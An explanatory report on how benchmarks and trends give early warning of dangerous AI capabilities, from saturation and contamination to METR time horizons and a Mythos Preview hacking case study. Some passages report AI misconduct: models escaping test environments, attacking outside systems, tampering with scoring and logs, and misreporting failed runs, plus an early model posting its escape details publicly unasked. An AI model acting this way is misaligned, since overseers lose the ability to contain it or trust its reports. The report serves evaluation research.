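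Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a sound test is saturated, with scores near the maximum, models have mastered the task. For a dangerous capability, this would mean that the test has already given its warning. It can give no further warning, because a slightly better model and a far better one will both score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so that test cannot measure any later improvement.

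A test that is far too hard is also uninformative. Suppose all its tasks are equally difficult, and each step of progress multiplies a model's odds of solving one by 2.7. Starting from 1%, the scores after each step would be 3%, 7%, 17%, 35%, 59%, 80%, 91%, 97% and 99%. On a test of 50 tasks, the first step adds about one correct answer, which could be luck. Although progress is steady, the scores barely move at first, then rise quickly, then level off. Mixing easy and hard tasks spreads the rise over more steps, which is another reason to include the wide range of difficulty that Shevlane and colleagues wanted.

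The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in March 2026, and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading models scored under 1% at the time. About six months later, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space described both ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as completely saturated on the day of the model's launch. Anyone who had relied on ARC-AGI-3 for a warning would have had little time to act.

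Partial marks can help with tests that are too hard. AA-Briefcase gives models weeks-long office projects based on thousands of emails, messages and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Counting the individual requirements met gives more information, because a model that goes from meeting a third of them to half has improved, even if it still completes no project.

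### Leaked answers and cheating

Scores can also rise without any gain in the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways for a model to get hold of answers or shortcuts:

- The training data contain the questions and answers, perhaps reworded. Keeping the test private prevents this.
- The training data contain the material that the question writers used. A private genetics test based on published case reports has this problem from the start.
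- The model learned the outcome of an event that the question asks it to predict.
- The questions are new but follow a familiar pattern, so the model can skip the intended reasoning. It may then fail when someone changes the names or numbers.
- The model finds the answers during the test, for example in leftover files or on the web.

Keeping a test set private only prevents leaks of the questions themselves, which may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from it. Even those leaks are hard for outsiders to rule out, because only the developer can search a closed model's training data. Leaks can also raise scores a lot. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model's scores to the level of GPT-4, which was far more capable at the time.

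Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has compared scores on public and private tasks. The public tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations, and Mercor wrote the private ones to be of the same kind.

| Model | Public tasks | Unpublished tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
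| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on the unpublished ones. Developers may have trained the other models on material closer to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder or suit Fable 5 better. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from leaks, but it shows that a ranking based on public scores can be wrong about new work of the same type.

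Models also cheat during tests. The most serious case was the security incident of July 2026, which contributed to OpenAI's later slowdown. Angulo and colleagues recount that models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked another organisation's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached the answers, but independent investigators concluded that they had targeted the scoring program. Guarding against changes to the scoring requires a different defence from guarding the answers, such as a scorer that the model cannot reach.

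The investigators also found that the records of what the models had done were altered, so testers cannot always detect cheating by reading those records. This was one incident, in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. In October, Stewart (2026) reported a less dramatic case in *The Epoch Brief*, in which GPT-6 Astra found a way to break a board-game benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI.

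Inflated scores cause false alarms, because a model that has memorised the answers to a weapons quiz looks more dangerous than it is. They can also cause missed alarms. If leaked answers have already raised weak models' scores to 95%, a model with the real ability will score barely higher. A model that cheats on a hacking test by breaking out of the test environment has shown hacking skill, so a company that discarded the result as invalid would lose strong evidence of a dangerous capability.

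Faulty tests can also make scores too low. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected working solutions. They found some kind of documented problem in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch of eight, Epoch's reviewers approved one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

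Better reporting would make these errors easier to spot. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers check a set of model reports and evaluation papers. Only 13% of the documents stated how much effort or computing power went into getting the model to perform, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. The readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the percentage is rough.

### Quiz questions and whole jobs

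A model can legitimately earn a high score and still be unable to do the work the score seems to represent. Most benchmark questions give the model everything it needs and have a single answer that a program can check. For example, a hacking puzzle may give the model a program known to contain a flaw, whereas a real attacker must choose a target, find a way in and avoid being noticed. A model that answers virology questions well may still be poor at guiding someone through laboratory work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes consistent gaps between the abilities AI agents show on benchmarks and what they do reliably in practice.

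Epoch AI measured this gap using its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Graders scored the results against Epoch's standards for its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

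Hong and colleagues caution that 65% still counts as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models under study. Multiple-choice exams don't test whether a model can notice that its own experiment has gone wrong.

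A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index would have shown a company which models ranked highest, but not whether they were good enough to do the work.

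Combining benchmarks can also hide differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the concern is hacking, ranking the models by overall score could identify the wrong one as more dangerous.

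Epoch's tasks are few and reflect the needs of one research organisation. They are also harmless, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would carry out an attack. Still, serious attacks resemble jobs more than quizzes, because they involve many steps and require noticing and correcting mistakes. This suggests that quiz scores will often exaggerate what a model can do alone.

This is only partly reassuring, because a model can fall well short of an employee's standard and still give substantial help to someone who wants to do harm. Hong and colleagues note that flawed work can be useful to a person who checks and repairs it. A criminal could check and repair a flawed attack plan in the same way. Attackers may also be able to try many times and need only one success, whereas an employer wants good work every time.

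### What better benchmarks cost

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most of these faults belong to old or badly made tests. Testers can write harder questions, replace them regularly, and give models whole projects to complete with the tools a person would use. Each change helps to some extent, but makes the test slower, more expensive, or harder to compare with earlier ones.

Writing harder questions takes experts, and the questions may help only briefly, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. Making a task harder can also make it less realistic. According to Epoch AI's review of benchmarks based on paid work, professionals wrote the tasks for one of them, APEX-Agents, and AI models were then used to help make the tasks harder. Epoch could not tell how far this had moved the tasks away from the professionals' actual work.

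Replacing questions regularly makes leaks less harmful and gives developers less time to tune their models to the test. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest rotating hidden sets of questions and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. But scores from different versions of a benchmark are not directly comparable, so testers have to run old models on the new questions or link the versions statistically, as Ho and colleagues did. Hiding questions also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

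Agent-based tests, in which a model works through a project with software tools, come closest to real tasks. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which an AI agent matched a paid professional rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, which leaves the test far from saturated. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise does not reflect progress in the models alone.

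Running such a test takes a lot of work. The news site The Decoder reports that the agents had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time for each project. Human evaluators compared every result with a professional's work. More realistic tests can also be easier to cheat on, because tools and long working sessions give models more opportunities to look up answers or interfere with the scoring.

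Even without human graders, testing the newest models is expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, one run of a 1,000-task benchmark would cost about $27,000, and five runs, to reduce the effect of luck, would cost more than $130,000. Stewart reports that Epoch AI researchers estimate the cost of any fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 47% per quarter. But a warning system benefits less from this than other users do, because it has to test the newest models, which are usually the most expensive.

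A large AI company can afford these sums more easily than an outside tester can, but the time that tests take is a problem for both. If an agent-based test took six weeks to run and grade, and models' time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow by more than a third of a doubling before anyone saw the result. The company could use a cheap quiz to decide when to run the slow test, much as Google does with its lighter checks. This would work only if the quiz had questions that current models still get wrong and that require abilities the dangerous task also requires.

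## Whether trends in test scores predict what comes next

A series of scores may give a warning even if each score is unreliable. If a test always overstates models' real ability by a factor of ten, real ability still grows at the measured rate but reaches any given level later. If ability doubles every seven months, a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so real ability is about two years behind the measurements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* about the best-known series of AI test results, from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to AI that could do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

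The argument requires the error to stay about the same size as models improve. If it grows or shrinks, the trend itself is wrong.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon counts the time a skilled person would need for a task, not the time the model takes.

The calculation starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software. Picking out a certain kind of file from a list, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a physics simulation takes nine minutes, converting data from one format to another 56 minutes, and the longest tasks about 30 hours.

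Skilled people then attempt the tasks while METR times them. For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version.

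AI models attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates p, the chance of success, to t, the length of the task in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success:

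| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4.3 hours | 23% |
| 17 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks that take about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio for real models.

Finally, METR plots the leading models' time horizons against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the time horizons without using release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

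A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks, but it tends to do some of them every time and others never, and the time horizon does not show which tasks are which. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Under METR's formula, about 60% of these sets would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

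### The pace so far

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching about 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress has since been much faster. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that trend continues, they would reach a one-month time horizon by about September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

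The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar speed-up in hacking. In its tests, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

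The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. The estimate was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results over a similar period. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that the pace was real, although programming and hacking require many of the same skills.

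AISI's measurements were least informative for the newest models. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI says this limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. A large jump in ability can therefore put models beyond the test's range when a precise measurement would be most useful.

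Models have also improved more on tasks a computer can check than on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on the design tasks, though, where METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

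One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Forecasts from trends on such tasks may be too early for dangers that require good judgement, such as an AI system that can run its own research programme.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters have used METR's series heavily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A few forecasts are now old enough to check.

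In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she had made that January. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

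In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her January forecast was much too low, and she guessed models' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The table compares these forecasts with METR's November figure. The first row extends the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes.

| Forecast or measurement | Time horizon | For |
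|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, from March 2025 | 6 hours | November 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours (range 15 to 40) | End of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours | End of 2026 |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours | November 2026 |

The original trend was too slow by more than a factor of four. Cotra's January forecast now looks about right, and her March revision looks too high. The comparison is rough, because METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks and models might have scored differently on the tasks Cotra had in mind.

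The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace METR estimates, so a forecaster could not tell from this measurement whether the model was on trend or far ahead of it. Cotra acknowledged the problem and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours, and AI agents had built large pieces of software, such as a compiler, that would have taken a person weeks or months.

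Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would still be a meaningful measure beyond a few weeks of work. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a company can split a year-long project into many shorter jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate well, they might be able to make progress on projects of any length. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a large project is difficult. But if it works even partly, models could become able to do year-long projects well before a straight-line extrapolation of METR's graph reaches one year.

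After METR updated its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold per year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate was still tenfold per year.

### How reliable the measurements are

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing has held up to criticism better than its time horizons for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR treats these times as exact and leaves out failed attempts, which were almost half of all attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper.

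Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the task lengths equally does not change the slope.

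ErnestScribbler describes one possible error that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which would change the slope of the trend and make the measured doubling time wrong.

The time a task takes can depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A ten-hour task for one person may therefore be a one-hour task for another, which makes it hard to state a danger threshold in hours.

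Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally. In January 2026, METR increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

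Even so, small changes in the analysis mattered. In March, METR (2026) said that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as its tasks saturated. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model had lowered time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones, so the mistake had made progress look slightly too fast.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that each doubling in the length of a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting. It was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although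 both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than METR has tested, though they do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. If it were flat for tasks between 40 and 200 hours long, a small improvement in models could make the time horizon jump fivefold. If it were steep, the time horizon could stall while models kept improving.

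Another objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI ability has a proper scale. Each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that each extra point on a benchmark, or each extra hour of time horizon, is the same amount of ability. By METR's measure, the time horizon rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. If every hour were the same amount of ability, that increase would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

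Lewis shows that the apparent shape of progress depends on the scale. METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on the tasks, so a steady rise in score looks like accelerating growth in hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a nearly straight line. Lewis considers the two essentially the same graph with different vertical axes.

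This is a strong objection to claims that AI has become, say, twice as capable. It matters less for early warning, which only requires predicting when models will reach a threshold. If a company sets its danger threshold at a 40-hour time horizon, relabelling the axis does not change when models reach it. To predict that date, the company still has to choose a curve, and past data do not determine which one is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

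### Predicting an ability before it appears

Scores show no trend until models begin to succeed at a task, and researchers have long argued over whether they can predict an ability before then. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which smaller models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them.

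Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it does each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
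|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step can thus rise from 50% to 80% with little effect on its final score, and a much smaller rise after that can improve the score sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked much less sudden.

Their argument helps testers, but sudden dangers are still possible. An attack on a computer network may fail because of one bad step, so all-or-nothing scoring can be the right measure of harm. A model could then become dangerous quickly even though its underlying skill had grown smoothly. Testers can see this coming if they know what the individual steps are and measure them.

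Later research has tried to forecast abilities more directly. Snell and colleagues' method, which gives small models extra training on a task, also requires testers to know which ability to look for. Kwa and colleagues mention work by Owen and by Pimpale and colleagues that uses computing power and other measures to forecast benchmark scores. Such a forecast helps with early warning only if the benchmark measures something close to the dangerous ability.

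*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a modest test to the queries a released model receives. This method can reveal a danger already present in the model that is too rare to appear in the test, but it does not predict what the next model will learn.

Developers can also measure a model's loss before the model can do any particular task. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Loss measures how badly it does this, and developers can often forecast it from smaller training runs. OpenAI has published a version of this measure, called log-perplexity, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

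Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharp break in these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026, or seven times as fast.

A company that tracks a model's loss during training can notice such a change before running any benchmark for dangerous capabilities. But extending the trend from 2022 to 2025 would not have predicted the break. The loss also averages over a very large number of small predictions, so it does not show which abilities have improved. A model that gets better at predicting ordinary code might gain little or a great deal of skill at finding security flaws.

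AI progress is speeding up, possibly in part because AI systems now do some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If better models speed up research further, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time will tend to underestimate progress.

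### From pace to particular dangers

Trends on benchmarks may also differ from trends in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

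A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. A growing gap would undermine the case for relying on trends, which depends on the error staying fairly constant.

Kwa and colleagues had found otherwise in 2025. They rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones.

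Naam's comparison covers only a few months, and his benchmark figures are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measurements by METR. METR also checked that a person could complete every task in its 2025 collection, whereas employees may ask a model for things that nobody could do. The true gap may therefore be less than 33-fold, but it is probably still large. Nobody yet has a long enough record of real work to tell whether it is growing.

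Many dangers have no time-horizon trend to extend. The measure works for software because tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this relationship to be weak, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically useful tasks. Helping someone make a biological weapon involves laboratory work, which a program cannot easily score. A rising time horizon in software is at most indirect evidence that models are getting better at helping people make such weapons.

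Even in hacking, the average length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to which attacks it can carry out. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model with a ten-hour time horizon might fail at a particular two-hour attack, or might already be able to carry out one that would take an expert a week.

The measured pace still helps a company decide how urgently to prepare. If the doubling time falls, the company can test more often and start on safeguards sooner, even without knowing exactly where the danger threshold lies. But to learn whether a model can already carry out a particular attack, the company has to test the model on that attack or a very similar one.

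## A test case from 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic, AISI and several outside groups tested the model's hacking and published their results, so readers can check which tests detected the new ability, and when.

### Signs before April 2026

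AISI has tracked how well AI models can hack since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. By February 2026, AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking tasks had fallen below five months.

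Anthropic saw the same rise on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the puzzles that Anthropic used, Opus 4.5 solved 79%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 93%. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and wrote that it expected scores on other hacking benchmarks to improve quickly too. It also wrote in Opus 4.6's safety report that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression", a passage that *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes.

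Anthropic therefore knew two months before the announcement that its usual measure had stopped working. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also did not define a level of hacking ability that would require stronger safeguards, so there was no warning level either. Anthropic had decided to keep assessing the risk as models improved.

The evidence on Opus 4.6 was also partly reassuring. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, which means building a working attack that uses the flaw. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In March, Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version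 of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

### Benchmark scores at the announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on two public hacking benchmarks. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles ten times each, and the model solved them every time. *Section 3*, an online summary of the report's chapter on hacking, also lists a score of 100% for Opus 4.6, so Cybench showed no difference in hacking ability between the two models. Anthropic had found that its grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong, which probably explains why the Opus 4.6 score is higher than the 93% it published in February.

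The other benchmark, CyberGym, uses 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to crash the program by triggering it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell by about half, but the gain looked like an ordinary improvement from one model to the next.

CyberGym understated the change partly because Opus 4.6 had left little room for a higher score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that about 5% of the benchmark's flaw descriptions were too vague for a model to identify the right flaw. Leading models could also crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any flaw counted, so many of their failures came from triggering a different flaw from the one described. Epoch AI suspected that the benchmark was essentially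 saturated.

CyberGym also tests only whether a model can cause a crash. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants to take control of the computer, which is much harder. Opus 4.6 could already cause crashes but could rarely do more, so CyberGym could not show that Mythos Preview had learned to take control. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that no public benchmark of exploitation was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

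Anthropic did get one useful signal by combining benchmarks. It used Ho and colleagues' method to put about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks on one scale of general ability. On that scale, its best models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to match Mythos Preview's ability. This was evidence of faster progress in general, and Anthropic could not have used it to identify hacking as the danger.

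### Searching real software

Anthropic learned more by giving the model real programs to examine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team spent several weeks having the model look for flaws that nobody had reported before, so leaked answers could not explain its success.

Mythos Preview reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security contractors had checked 198 of the reports by the time of the announcement. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

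The team also repeated the Firefox experiment. In 250 attempts, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29. This was a far larger change than either benchmark had shown, but almost all the successes used the same two flaws, so the figure of 181 makes the model's skill look broader than it was. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, the share of attempts that ended in full control fell from 72% to about 4%, according to *Section 3*. The test also left out some of the browser's protections, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

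Other signs came from people using the model. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. In an internal test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked.

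Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company that checked for dangerous abilities only when it trained a model specifically for hacking would have missed them.

These tests also had weaknesses. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed in April, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not verify most of the results. The search did not produce a score that other companies could compare with their own models' scores. It was also expensive to repeat, since a thousand runs on OpenBSD alone cost nearly $20,000, not including fees for experts to check the reports.

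### The simulated networks

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, but each puzzle tests only a few skills in isolation, so AISI had also built two cyber ranges to test whole attacks.

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can measure how far a model got even when it does not finish.

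The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it at first because it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a different point in training. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners. So AISI's first published results came from a weaker version than the one companies were using.

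The difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, one would beat the other by three or more about 37% of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because no model had done so before.

Both ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems without human help, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The system card reports that in a harder test, the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured,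 up-to-date isolated environment.

In another respect, the results may understate what the model could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, but the model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and a determined attacker could pay for more tokens.

### The sceptics and the newer benchmarks

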